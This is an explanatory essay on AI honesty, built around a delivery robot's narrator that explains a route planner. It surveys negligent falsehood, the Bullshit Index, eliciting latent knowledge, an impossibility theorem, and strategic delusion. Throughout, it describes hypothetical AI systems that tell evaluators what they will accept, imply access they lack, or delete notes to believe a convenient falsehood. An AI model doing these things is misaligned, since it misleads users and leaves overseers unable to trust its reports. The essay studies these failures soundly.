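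Both norms forbid a narrator that has only the map from saying "pedestrians" without qualification, and they forbid an unqualified "battery" even if it happens to be right. They disagree about reasonable mistakes. If two column headings in the log were swapped, a careful narrator could read the log and still name the wrong cost. Lackey's norm permits that report. Under Williamson's, the narrator has broken the rule but is excused because its belief was reasonable. Neither verdict implies that the narrator was dishonest. Critics complain that the appeal to excuses only multiplies the senses in which an assertion can be proper.

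The standard may also vary with the situation. Sanford Goldberg thinks it depends partly on what the speaker and hearer can each reasonably assume the other expects, given their needs and how good the available information is likely to be. This would make the standard high for the robot's narrator. A planner that adds up numbers can keep an exact record of them, so residents have reason to expect more than an onlooker's guess.

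Some philosophers doubt that assertion has a rule of its own. Greenberg's *There Is No (Sui Generis) Norm of Assertion* argues that because assertion is an action, general norms on action can explain why some assertions are wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?* reports a related doubt from Peter Pagin: chess players rarely disagree about the rules and can look them up when they do, whereas philosophers disagree about assertion even in particular cases. If Greenberg is right, giving a resident an ungrounded explanation is wrong for much the same reason as lending someone a ladder you haven't checked. This view is useful here because people could hold a narrator's output to this standard without deciding whether it is a full assertion.

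### Negligent falsehoods

Evans and colleagues propose a standard of this practical kind. They want AI systems to avoid negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. A judgement of negligence takes three factors into account:

- the information the system had access to;
- the ability of AI systems of the time to understand the topic;
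- the standards of evidence that apply, which may differ between fields.

The comparison is with AI systems in general, not with the system being examined. Otherwise a company could excuse its product's falsehoods by deploying a system that was weak, or seemed to be. One of their examples is a system that sells hats and claims they block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one type. If nearly every other system in the same position would have said something more accurate, or "I don't know", the claim was negligent.

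Social and legal penalties for lying often depend on whether the speaker intended to deceive, and Evans and colleagues think it is unclear how to apply that test to an AI system. Their standard does not depend on the speaker's motive, but it still covers deliberate lies if the system could have recognised them as probably false.

They suggest that evaluators could give each statement an accuracy score between 0 and 1, using everything they know when they evaluate it, and that a group of benchmark AI systems could score it too. A statement would be negligent if both scores fell below a threshold. The table applies this test to the robot, using invented scores and a threshold of 0.5, and assuming that the benchmark systems receive only the information the narrator had.

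| What the narrator had | What it said | Evaluators | Benchmark | Negligent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cost table | "To keep away from pedestrians" | 0.05 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Only a map | "To keep away from pedestrians" | 0.05 | 0.45 | Yes |
| A map and a reliable-looking but false note that this planner puts pedestrians first | "To keep away from pedestrians" | 0.05 | 0.70 | No |
| Only a map | "I can't see the scores, but my best guess is pedestrians" | 0.95 | 0.95 | No |

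Negligence and dishonesty do not coincide here. The narrator that misread the cost table receives the lowest benchmark score, although it told the resident nothing false about its access. The narrator with the misleading note is not negligent, although its unqualified answer may also have led the resident to think that it had seen the scores. Evaluators could try to catch this by scoring the implied claim separately. Evans and colleagues already propose weighing the possible meanings of an ambiguous statement by how likely listeners are to adopt them.

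A statement that is more likely true than false can still be negligent if it suggests far more confidence than the evidence supports. Evans and colleagues would be lenient towards statements hedged with uncertainty. They would even let a system say that the Earth seems flat to it, if it added that almost every scientist disagrees. They recognise that systems might then add caveats to every sentence, but expect users to find this irritating and choose systems that use fewer.

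### Indifference to truth

Some speakers don't check their claims because they don't care whether the claims are true. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called what they produce "bullshit". A bullshitter pretends to be passing on information but wants to influence the audience. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth to hide it, a bullshitter largely ignores whether the statements are true.

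*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reviews attempts to apply the idea of bullshit to language models. Hicks and colleagues distinguish "soft" bullshit, which is mere indifference to truth, from "hard" bullshit, which also misleads people about the speaker's aims. Bergstrom and Ogbunu object to treating the model as an agent with beliefs, and define its bullshit by its designers' intentions. Liang and colleagues think the model itself can bullshit, and refer to its "effective" beliefs and intentions, meaning how it represents reality and which outcomes it prioritises.

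Another objection is that indifference is an attitude, and a system that can't care about anything can't be indifferent either. That may be a good reason to avoid Frankfurt's word, but it leaves a question that researchers can test, which is whether a model's claims depend on what it represents as true. Liang and colleagues measure this with their Bullshit Index:

BI = 1 − |*r*|

Here *r* is the correlation between *p*, the probability the model assigns to a statement, and *y*, which is 1 if the model claims the statement is true and 0 if it claims it is false. An index near 0 means the claims closely follow the beliefs, and an index near 1 means the two are almost unrelated.

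Suppose a narrator has to answer yes or no to whether pedestrians decided each of four trips. Its degrees of belief that they did are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Policy | Answers | *r* | BI |
|---|---|---|---|
| It says what it thinks more likely | yes, yes, no, no | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| It says the opposite | no, no, yes, yes | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| It ignores its beliefs | yes, no, no, yes | 0 | 1 |

The liar and the sincere narrator have the same low index, as Frankfurt's account would predict, and only the sign of *r* distinguishes them. The index would be undefined for a narrator that always answered "yes", because its claims would not vary and so could not be correlated with anything.

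In their main experiment, an AI shopping assistant helped users find a product with a certain feature. In some scenarios, the assistant had information that the cheapest product had the feature. In others, it had information that the product lacked the feature, or no information either way. The researchers compared a small model, Llama-3-8b, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of training that rewards answers people rate highly.

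| What the assistant's information said about the feature | Claimed the product had it, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The middle row is closest to the case of a narrator without access to the reasoning it describes. The assistant expressed uncertainty in 62.3 per cent of these scenarios before training and in 9.7 per cent afterwards. The Bullshit Index rose by about 0.29. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it.

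This conclusion depends on how they measured belief. They asked the model multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it gave to the first token (a small piece of text) of its answer. A gap between that probability and what the model says in a sales conversation might reflect the change of format as well as indifference to truth. The model was also small, even for 2025, and was trained for immediate satisfaction. The result shows that a model can start claiming things it has no information about, but it doesn't show that current models generally do.

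The index also doesn't measure whether beliefs have good grounds. A narrator that forms a firm belief from every map it sees, and always reports that belief, would score close to 0. Liang and colleagues intend this, since they want to separate honest mistakes from indifference. But a narrator with a low score may still be speaking without grounds.

Caveats don't always help. Liang and colleagues count "weasel words", vague qualifiers that avoid any firm claim, as a form of bullshit. "Various factors may have influenced the route" is nearly impossible to refute, and the resident learns neither why the planner chose the route nor what the narrator could see. "I can't see the planner's scores" is much more useful because it identifies the missing evidence.

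### Honest belief in the courts

Courts have long had to decide how to treat people who carelessly make false statements. In *Derry v Peek* (1889), a tramway company had told investors that it had the right to use steam power. It needed official consent, which the directors expected to get but mostly did not. Sir Henry Peek, who had bought shares, sued the directors for deceit and lost in the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom.

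Lord Herschell said in *Derry v Peek* that fraud requires a false statement made knowingly, without belief in its truth, or recklessly, "careless whether it be true or false". He regarded recklessness as a special case of lacking belief, since someone who doesn't care whether a statement is true has no real belief in it. A person who makes a false statement but honestly believes it has not committed fraud, even without reasonable grounds for the belief. But the lack of reasonable grounds can be evidence of fraud. Lord Herschell says, in a passage quoted by the legal research company Alexi, that the grounds may be so poor that a court concludes the speaker never held the belief.

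Having only a map doesn't make the narrator's report dishonest, but it is a reason to ask whether the narrator believed anything about the planner or would have agreed to any reason someone suggested.

In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), the House of Lords accepted that a person who relies on a careless statement can sometimes recover losses without proving fraud. An advertising agency had relied on a bank's favourable reference for a customer who then failed to pay. The bank still won, because it had given the reference "without responsibility". English law therefore treats negligent misstatement as a separate wrong from deceit, and a clear disclaimer can affect liability for it. The narrator that admits it has seen only the route is in a similar position to the bank, with the advantage of also explaining why people shouldn't rely on it.

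The closest legal parallel to a false claim about one's grounds is *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2015. Omnicare, a pharmacy services company, had told investors that it believed its contracts were lawful. The investors sued under a statute that, as the law firm Gibson Dunn (2015) explains, covers untrue statements of material fact and omissions that make a statement misleading. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the court held that a pure opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But the company can be liable if it did not sincerely hold the opinion, or if it left out important facts about its inquiry or knowledge that conflict with what a reasonable investor would take from the statement.

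Justice Kagan's opinion gives the example of a company that says "We believe our conduct is lawful" without having consulted a lawyer. The company may sincerely believe it, but investors would expect such a statement to rest on legal advice. A narrator that says "I believe it was avoiding pedestrians" without having looked at the scores misleads residents in the same way, because they expect it to have looked. Residents can tell from "I believe" that the narrator could be wrong, but not that it never looked.

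The analogy is limited, even for people, because *Omnicare* concerns formal documents that investors can expect a company to have checked, and the statute does not require an intention to deceive. The ruling therefore supports the claim that silence about one's grounds can mislead, but not the claim that it is always dishonest.

The legal analogy is weaker still for a model. Under *Derry v Peek*, liability for deceit depends on honest belief, and a court can examine what directors wrote at the time and question them about it. A narrator may have no settled belief, and its later account of what it believed is newly generated text with the weakness that Sarkar describes. A court can also ask what a reasonable person would have checked, but there is no equally familiar idea of a reasonable narrator, so Evans and colleagues have to construct one from other AI systems. Damages also don't affect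 a narrator as they would a director, which leaves open who should pay.

### Ninety-five per cent confident, sixty per cent right

A speaker can also misrepresent its grounds by giving an inaccurate confidence figure. Suppose the narrator gives the planner's reason for 100 trips, says each time that it is 95 per cent confident, and is right 60 times. A calibrated narrator would have been right about 95 times, and bad luck can't explain the difference. Even over just ten trips, a narrator with a 95 per cent chance of being right each time would get six or fewer right in only about one in a thousand sets of ten.

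Whether this is an error or a misrepresentation depends on how confident the narrator was. If it was about 95 per cent confident, it reported its confidence sincerely but overestimated its ability to read the planner. If it was about 60 per cent confident and said 95, it misrepresented its confidence. It may also have had no degree of confidence at all and written "95 per cent" because confident explanations usually contain such figures. In that case the number was uninformative, like the "100 per cent" that one activation oracle gave for both a right and a wrong answer.

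The score of 60 out of 100 is the same in all three cases, so an engineer needs other evidence. One option is to let the narrator pay to open the cost table before it answers. Say that a wrong answer costs it 10 points and opening the table costs 2. If *p* is its probability of being right without the table, its expected loss from not looking is

10 × (1 − *p*)

At 95 per cent confidence, the expected loss from answering without looking is 0.5, so the narrator should answer. At 60 per cent it is 4, so the narrator should look. The two options are equally good at 80 per cent. A narrator that claims 95 per cent confidence but regularly chooses to look despite the penalty is acting as if its confidence were below 80 per cent. This is only evidence that its confidence is lower than it claims, because it may not understand the bet or may open files out of habit.

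The engineer could also show the narrator its record. Until then, the narrator may have had no way to discover that it was overconfident. If it accepts that the record is relevant but still says "95 per cent" about similar trips, ignorance no longer excuses it. Either it has negligently failed to apply what it was told, or it is now stating a confidence it doesn't have.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee honesty. Evans and colleagues describe a system that gives 90 per cent probability to nine clearly true statements and one clearly false one. It is perfectly calibrated, but it can choose the false statement strategically. Similarly, a narrator could report reliably on a hundred routine trips, then use the trust it earned to mislead people about a trip that injured somebody.

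### What developers require

The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 covers some of this. Its account of honesty includes calibration, so Claude should acknowledge uncertainty or lack of knowledge where relevant, and should not convey more or less confidence than it has. Claude should also never try to create a false impression, including by a misleading implication. This would rule out deliberately letting a resident think that the narrator had seen the scores. The word "try" limits the rule, though, because a narrator that had never considered whether it had access to the scores would not be trying to create a false impression.

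The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec put more emphasis on the effect on the user. Their rule of thumb is that the assistant should communicate uncertainty whenever this would or should influence what the user does, taking into account how much harm a wrong answer might cause. They also rank possible answers from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. By this ranking, the narrator that offered "pedestrians" as a guess did better than the one that stated it flatly, but both would have done better to say they didn't know.

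Neither document covers a narrator's access to a separate planner in this much detail, so a developer would have to specify what the narrator should disclose. A simple rule would be to give the source along with the reason, as in "according to the planner's cost table" or "judging only from the map".

### A fault of care or of honesty

A defender of the narrator can accept these standards and still argue that negligence is a failure of care, not of honesty. A doctor who misreads an X-ray because she is rushing has let her patient down but has not been dishonest with him. *Derry v Peek* makes the same distinction, as did Bernard Williams when he treated Accuracy and Sincerity as separate virtues.

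The reply is right about the narrator that misread the cost table and about one that didn't open the table because it sincerely thought the map was enough. More care would have prevented both mistakes.

But suppose the doctor hasn't looked at the X-ray and tells the patient, "It shows no fracture." She may sincerely expect that result, and may even be right, but she is still being dishonest because she knows she hasn't looked. A narrator does much the same if it internally represents that it has no access to the planner's scores, yet gives the planner's reason as if it had seen them. It could avoid this without investigating anything, because it already has the information it is leaving out.

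Honesty requires a narrator to be sincere about its access to the planner as well as about the planner itself, but it does not require good grounds. A narrator with no access can be honest if it says, "I can't see why it chose that road." The difficult case is a narrator that doesn't keep track of what it has and hasn't seen. It can't be insincere about its access if it has no record of that access, and telling it to be more careful may achieve little if it can't keep track. Its developers could have given it that ability, or had the system display the source of each explanation automatically.

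## What a narrator learns when people grade its answers

Developers could try to improve the delivery robot's narrator by having people grade its answers and training it to give answers like those marked correct. But the graders may know no more about the planner than the residents do. If they see only the route and a map, they will probably accept "to keep away from pedestrians" as the reason for the route, and the narrator will learn to give that answer. Even if every grade is right, the narrator may learn to predict what the graders will accept instead of reporting on the planner.

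*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out this problem. It is a report for the Alignment Research Center, which researches how to make powerful AI systems safe. Latent knowledge is what a model has worked out but does not show in its normal output. Eliciting it means training the model to answer questions about it.

### The SmartVault

Their example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with many sensors and machines. Its owners can watch the room through a camera, but the machinery is too complicated for them to operate, so an AI system does it for them. The system has three parts:

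- The predictor takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video that the camera would record next.
- A second model, trained on people's judgements, scores how good each predicted video looks.
- A search tries many sequences of actions and carries out the one with the best score.

The score depends only on the video, so a plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, or makes the camera show an old picture of the room, can score as well as one that stops a thief. More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues worry that a capable enough system would find plans that fool all of them.

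The predictor, however, seems to have information about what happened, since it could hardly predict what a hacked camera will show without taking the hacking into account. People therefore add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's processing and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" The reporter is a narrator that can use everything the predictor has worked out. People train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer correctly in cases they can't judge.

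### Two reporters with the same training loss

To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues imagine that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a set of variables joined by arrows. Each arrow shows that the probabilities of one variable depend on another. The predictor works in three steps.

1. It sets the variables for the first part of the video and for the actions to their known values.
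2. It calculates the probabilities of all the other variables, such as where each object is and whether someone has tampered with the camera.
3. It reads off the probabilities for the second part of the video.

The people who label the training examples have their own Bayes net, with different variables from the predictor's. One of their variables might be the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The predictor might instead have a separate variable for what is at each point in space.

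One possible reporter, the direct translator, uses the predictor's variables to calculate the people's variables. To locate the diamond, it searches the points in space for the one that contains the diamond, then checks whether that point is in the vault or in the bag. It answers the question from the result.

Another possible reporter, the human simulator, ignores most of what the predictor has computed. It uses only the video and the actions to calculate what a person who saw them would believe, whereas the direct translator reports what that person should believe.

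| What happens to the diamond | Used in training? | Direct translator: is it in the room? | Human simulator: is it in the room? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays where it is | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in full view | Yes | "No" | "No" |
| A thief clumsily covers the camera and takes it | Yes | "No" | "No" |
| A thief swaps it for a perfect fake | No | "No" | "Yes" |

Training reduces a model's loss, which is a penalty for answers that differ from the labels. Both reporters match the correct labels in the first three cases, so they have the same loss. They differ only in the last case, which the training data leaves out because nobody watching the video could label it correctly. The loss therefore gives no reason to expect training to produce one reporter rather than the other.

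Christiano and colleagues accept that a real predictor would not reason this neatly. But they want a training method that works however the predictor reasons, so they reject any method that fails in even one possible case. They also doubt that a messier predictor would make the problem easier.

The robot's narrator could go wrong in the same way. Suppose its graders have a map that shows markets and hills, and its developers use only trips where the reason for the route is obvious. On one trip, a market fills the short road with people, and pedestrian risk decides the choice. On another, the short road climbs a steep hill, and battery use decides it. A narrator could get both right by reading the planner's cost table or by predicting what someone with the map would say. On the original trip, the map shows only that Route B is slower and quieter. A narrator that reads the cost table would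 give battery use as the reason, while one that predicts what someone with the map would say would give pedestrian risk.

### When the labels are wrong

Mistaken labels make matters worse because they favour the human simulator. Suppose graders label 1,000 of the robot's trips and get 20 wrong because the map misleads them. A narrator that correctly reports the planner's reasons will contradict those 20 labels, while one that predicts the graders' answers will match all 1,000. These errors push training towards the second narrator, which is the better model of how people produced the labels. Unpredictable slips, such as ticking the wrong box, would not have this effect.

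A few errors might not matter if training already favoured the direct translator for some other reason. Christiano and colleagues argue that if 10,000 examples were enough to train that reporter, developers could tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. To reach such a rate, they suggest that people could decline to label cases they are unsure about, another AI system could point out how a confident label might be wrong, and developers could recheck the few examples that most influenced the result. But these measures only remove the simulator's advantage, leaving the two reporters with the same loss.

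### Attempts to tell the reporters apart

One improvement is to have someone who knows the truth write the labels. Christiano and colleagues imagine a trusted person who operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then records what really happened. If the operator exploits one of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software, an ordinary observer may not think of it. A reporter that simulates this observer will then answer wrongly and lose marks.

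Training could still produce a reporter that simulates a better observer, one who checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter would match every label the operator could write, and would fail only when the system used a method that no person understands. Better labels can therefore keep the reporter accurate in harder cases, but they don't guarantee that it will always be accurate.

The robot's developers are in a stronger position because its planner adds up numbers that anyone can read. They can take every label from the cost table, including the label for the original trip. They would lose this advantage if they replaced the planner with a neural network whose reasons nobody could read.

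Another approach is to favour simpler reporters, but with a large enough predictor, this could favour the human simulator. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, but that model stays the same size as the predictor grows. A set of translations becomes more complicated as the predictor's way of representing the world moves further from ours, and could eventually be more complicated than the human simulator.

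In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better ideas. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, and 24 honourable mentions. One group of proposals considered two situations that look identical on camera. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has hacked the camera and stolen the diamond. The human simulator gives the same answer in both situations, while the direct translator gives different answers. The proposals therefore rewarded reporters whose answers changed when the predictor's internal state changed.

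The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a random seed, a starting number from which a program generates apparently random choices. Suppose a person who saw the video would think it 90 per cent likely that the diamond was in the room. The reporter could say "yes" for 90 per cent of the predictor's possible states and "no" for the rest, based on some detail unrelated to the diamond. Its answers would then depend on the state, as the proposals required, but would reveal nothing about the theft. Training would not penalize this, because in the easy cases the video is enough to determine the answer.

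The robot's developers might make a similar mistake if they noticed that the narrator nearly always answered "pedestrians" and began to reward variety. The narrator could learn to answer "battery" whenever the last digit of some score in the planner's log was even. Its answers would then depend on the log but would be no more accurate.

This counterexample needs only the assumption that simulating people is simpler than translating, which the 2021 report had already made, so the proposals received honourable mentions but no prizes. Some prize-winning proposals rewarded answers that help another AI system with a task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. Random answers are less useful for this. But the Alignment Research Center pointed out that a reporter could still use its answers to questions people don't know the answer to as a code, and so help the other system without telling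 people the truth.

### Whether the human simulator is dishonest

Christiano and colleagues describe the direct translator as honest and the human simulator as not honest, although they say they are not trying to define honesty. If honesty means stating only what one believes, whether each is honest depends on whose beliefs count.

In Christiano and colleagues' formal statement of the problem, a single model makes the predictions and answers the questions, so the reporter shares the predictor's knowledge. They count an answer as a failure only if the model gives it "despite knowing better", meaning that the model understands the question, its answer is clearly wrong, and it knows that the answer is wrong. They think the third condition is most likely to hold when a model correctly predicts the visible effects of an event while denying that the event took place. For example, a model might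 predict a normal-looking video because it has planned to install a fake diamond, then say that the real one is still in the room, as someone watching the video would believe.

The accountant, though, has connected what he knows to the question, and a human simulator might not have. It might be like the narrator that could identify c2 in the log as the deciding factor but not as the battery cost. A predictor might represent what is at every point in space, and so contain the answer to the question about the diamond, without any part of the model representing that answer in terms of diamonds. The requirement that the model understand the question partly addresses this, since a model that can predict how people would talk about diamonds in almost any situation evidently has the concept. But it may not have applied the concept to this case. The charge of dishonesty is therefore strongest when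 there is evidence that it has, for example if the model uses the fact that the diamond is missing to answer another question in words.

Alternatively, the reporter may be a separate model with its own beliefs, as the robot's narrator is. The predictor's knowledge then doesn't settle whether the reporter is honest, just as a spokesperson is not lying merely because a colleague knows better. A separate reporter could give the simulator's answer for several reasons:

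- It has looked only at the video and has concluded that the diamond is there. This is a sincere mistake about the diamond, although the reporter may still be insincere about its grounds if it lets people think it has consulted the predictor.
- It has worked out from the predictor's state that the diamond is gone, but says "yes" because a person would. It is stating what it believes is false, and so is dishonest.
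- It has a belief about what a person would say and none about the diamond. It then fails the narrow definition too, because it states something it doesn't believe, but it is not lying on the traditional definition.

The last of these is the most literal description of a human simulator, because the procedure calculates a person's conclusion rather than its own.

The robot's developers could at least test whether their narrator is simulating its graders by changing the numbers in the cost table while keeping the map and the route the same, and then changing the map while keeping the table the same. A translator should change its explanation only when the new numbers change the reason for the route, while a simulator should change its explanation only when the map changes. The test would not show what the narrator believes, because a narrator that follows the map may never have understood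 the table, or may have understood it and learned that graders prefer another answer. Asking the narrator what the planner would do next could help distinguish these two cases, provided that nobody had also used the map to grade its answers to those questions.

### An impossibility theorem

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the problem using causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with variables for an agent's decisions and rewards as well as for the world. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent can observe when it decides, and an arrow into a reward shows what the reward depends on.

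Their first example is an AI weather reporter that receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and decides how to answer a question about the weather. Sunshine affects the measurements, but neither the reporter nor its developers can observe it. The diagram has an arrow from sunshine to the measurements but none from sunshine to the reward, because developers can't reward an answer for matching something they can't check.

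The agent also has its own model of the world, which may differ from the true one. This allows Friedl and colleagues to define two properties of an answer *y* to a question about a variable *Y*:

- Truthful: *Y* really has the value *y*.
- Honest: according to the agent's own model and what it has observed, no other value of *Y* is more probable than *y*.

An honest answer is therefore the agent's best guess. This is more lenient than Marsili's criterion because an unqualified best guess can be honest even if the agent thinks it is probably false. Friedl and colleagues note that the definition would have to change if the question asked how confident the agent is.

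A person can be honest without being truthful, either because he lacks information or because he misunderstands how the information he has is connected with the truth. Suppose a football referee follows his linesmen, who are right 99 per cent of the time, and makes a wrong call when they are mistaken. Nobody in his position could have done better. Another referee has linesmen who are always right, but he wrongly believes they have taken bribes, so he ignores them and disallows a good goal.

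If both of these problems are absent, honesty and truthfulness coincide. The proof assumes that the agent observes enough to determine the true answer, and that it is capable enough to earn close to the highest possible reward however conditions change. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt shows that such an agent must have a nearly correct model of how its environment works. A perfect model would give the true answer a probability of 1, so a nearly correct one gives it more than a half. The agent's best guess is then always true, so an honest agent is also truthful.

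Rewarding true answers encourages honesty even in an agent that is sometimes wrong, because its best guess has the best chance of earning the reward. But in practice, developers can only reward answers that their evaluator judges to be true. The evaluator may be a person or an automatic check, so Friedl and colleagues refer to an "evaluation simulator" instead of a human simulator.

They prove two results about it. The first is that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that earns the highest possible reward is an evaluation simulator. This is the problem of mistaken labels again, but here it is certain to occur. The second result, the main theorem, covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Its proof is as follows.

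1. Consider two goals, giving the answer that is most probably true and giving the evaluator's answer.
2. The evaluator is always right in training, so the same answers are best for both goals.
3. An agent that pursues the second goal therefore does as well in training as an honest one.
4. If the training method is indifferent between agents that do equally well, it may produce the agent with the second goal.
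5. Outside training, there are cases in which the evaluator is wrong. In those cases, that agent gives the evaluator's answer instead of its own best guess.

One example is a model trained to judge whether code is correct. An engineer labels code that is simple enough to judge, and makes no mistakes. The model may learn to recognise either correct code or code that the engineer would call correct. Nobody can tell which it has learned until it judges code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice.

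The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows that such training can't guarantee an honest agent, but the training might still produce one, and the theorem gives no probability for either outcome. The result also depends heavily on the assumption of indifference. Friedl and colleagues call a training method indifferent between two agents if, for all its developers know, it could produce either. Given that assumption, it is not very surprising that training might produce the wrong one. The theorem is useful because it shows that a solution must give a reason why training should favour the honest agent over an equally successful simulator. For instance, the theorem would not apply if honest agents were reliably easier for training to find.

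The framework also assumes that the agent and its developers use the same set of variables, so there is no need to translate between different ways of representing the world. It assumes that the agent is never mistaken about what it observes and that every question refers unambiguously to one variable. The results that rely on Richens and Everitt also assume that the agent's answer affects only its reward, which would not be true if an operator changed the robot's route because of what the narrator said.

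The theorem concerns training that rewards agents for their behaviour, so it leaves open whether developers could do better by looking inside the model. Friedl and colleagues suggest that researchers try using evidence about a model's internal workings as feedback. The SmartVault example is a reason not to expect too much from this, because its reporter already has access to the predictor's internal state and can still learn to ignore everything except the video. The same uncertainty applies to an activation oracle that learns from questions with known answers and is then asked one that nobody can check. The evidence would have to show which of the available information the reporter actually uses.

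### When the beliefs belong to another system

The agent in the theorem reports its own beliefs about the world. To apply the theorem to the robot, we have to treat the planner as part of the world the narrator describes. The variable *Y* is then the planner's reason for choosing Route B. "Battery" is the truthful answer, and the honest answer is whichever reason the narrator assigns the highest probability.

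The referees correspond to two of the robot's narrators. One has only the map, which isn't enough to determine the planner's reason, so it can be honest and still wrong through no fault of its own. The other has enough information in the cost table but lacks the skill to read it correctly. If it misreads the numbers themselves, and not only what they imply, it also violates the assumption that the agent is never mistaken about what it observes.

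The diagram needs separate variables for the state of the world and the planner's estimate of it. Suppose the planner predicted that Route B would use little battery, but mud on the road made it use a lot. "It expected to save battery" would still accurately report the planner's reasoning. A grader who checked only the battery afterwards might mark this answer as false and teach the narrator to describe the world instead of the planner. Developers who want reports on the planner have to compare the answers with what the planner calculated at the time.

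There are therefore three sets of beliefs: the planner's about the roads, the narrator's about the planner, and the grader's about both. A direct translator has to get the planner's beliefs right, while an honest narrator only has to report its own. These two requirements are easy to conflate in the SmartVault, where one model both predicts and reports. The robot's planner and narrator are separate, so the narrator could be perfectly honest about its own beliefs without being a direct translator of the planner's.

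### Training explainers on judged explanations

Grading doesn't always make explanations less accurate. In *Translate Policy to Language*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained language models to explain other agents' decisions, using rewards that imitate human judgements of the explanations. They judge an explanation by whether it lets a reader work out what the agent decided.

1. The explainer receives a description of the situation, but not the agent's decision, and writes an account of the reasoning. Hiding the decision prevents it from simply restating it.
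2. A reader, which is another language model standing in for a person, sees the situation and the explanation and gives a probability to each possible decision.
3. The explainer receives a higher reward the more probability there is on the agent's true decision. Each sentence also earns credit for how much it raises that probability.
4. Training adjusts the explainer towards explanations with higher rewards.

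Language models are imperfect substitutes for people, and people disagree with each other, so the researchers trained another model on the judgements of three different readers instead of using the readers' probabilities directly. This model generates a range of likely judgements, and the researchers used the average as the reward. They prove that this can bring the rewards closer to human judgements if the readers' errors roughly follow the pattern the researchers assume.

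The researchers then gave the explanations to GPT-4o and counted how often it inferred the true decision. The tasks were fights in the strategy game StarCraft II, professional exam questions and math word problems.

| Task | Trained only on example explanations | Rewards directly from the readers | Rewards from the further model |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | 58.2% | 64.0% | 76.4% |
| Professional examinations | 68.9% | 70.3% | 77.2% |
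| Mathematics | 66.7% | 69.4% | 80.4% |

Some explanations stated the decision outright, but hiding it from GPT-4o lowered the results in the last column by only about two to four percentage points. The researchers also asked 45 people to predict decisions on the mathematics problems, with three samples each. They were right 89.2 per cent of the time with these explanations and 63.5 per cent of the time with explanations from the better of two rival methods.

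Unlike in the SmartVault case, the developers know the right answer. Yang and colleagues have a record of what the agent decided, so an explanation scores poorly if it sounds convincing but leads the reader to a different decision. An explainer therefore can't do well just by predicting what people would find plausible.

But the record contains the agent's decisions, not its reasons. For the delivery robot, "to save battery" and "to keep away from pedestrians" would both lead a reader to Route B, so both would earn a high reward on the original trip. The same is true of the examination questions. In the examples that Yang and colleagues give, the agent's actual decision is also the correct answer, so a reader could reach it through a sound argument that the agent never used.

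The developers of the robot could reduce this problem by including trips on which the two reasons favor different routes. On the busy day, for example, the planner still takes Route B, but a reader told that the robot keeps away from pedestrians would predict Route A, so the explanation would earn no reward.

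## False beliefs that serve a purpose: strategic delusion and deception without intent

Suppose the delivery robot's developers worry that graders are teaching the narrator to say things it doesn't believe. They could penalise any answer that doesn't match the narrator's internal beliefs. The narrator can avoid the penalty by working out the planner's real reason and reporting it, but also by coming to believe the false answer that the graders like. Evans and colleagues call this second outcome strategic delusion and raise it as a risk of enforcing honesty alone.

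### How a rule of honesty can reward a false belief

The scores in this example are made up. The planner made its choice because of the battery. Graders give 3 points for the answer "pedestrians" and 1 point for "battery", and the check deducts 5 points from any answer the narrator doesn't believe.

| The narrator believes | It says | Graders | Check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | "Battery" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
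| Battery | "Pedestrians" | 3 | −5 | −2 |
| Pedestrians | "Pedestrians" | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The deluded narrator scores highest, but only because the check penalizes insincerity. Without it, the insincere narrator would also have scored 3. If the developers instead deducted 5 points for every false answer, "battery" would score 1 and the false answer −2, whatever the narrator believed. This is another reason Evans and colleagues prefer a standard of truthfulness to a standard of honesty.

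Training can produce the false belief even if nobody wants it to. The developers in the example reward answers that are pleasant and sincere, and a narrator that holds the false belief about pedestrians can give answers that are both. A narrator that had just read the cost table correctly would be hard to delude, so training might teach it to misread the table or not to read it.

A developer could also create the false belief deliberately. Evans and colleagues think this might be even more harmful, because the developer could use the system where its delusion misleads users most and interferes least with the system's work. The robot's developer might train one narrator on documents claiming that the robot puts pedestrians first, and use it only to talk to residents. Engineers would use a different narrator that reads the cost table, so the false belief would never interfere with repairs.

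Finally, a system might change its own beliefs when it wanted to state a falsehood, which would be easiest if the change could be temporary. For example, before a resident calls, a narrator that relies on written notes might delete the cost table and replace "battery decided the last trip" with "this planner puts pedestrians first". It would then believe what it told the resident about pedestrians.

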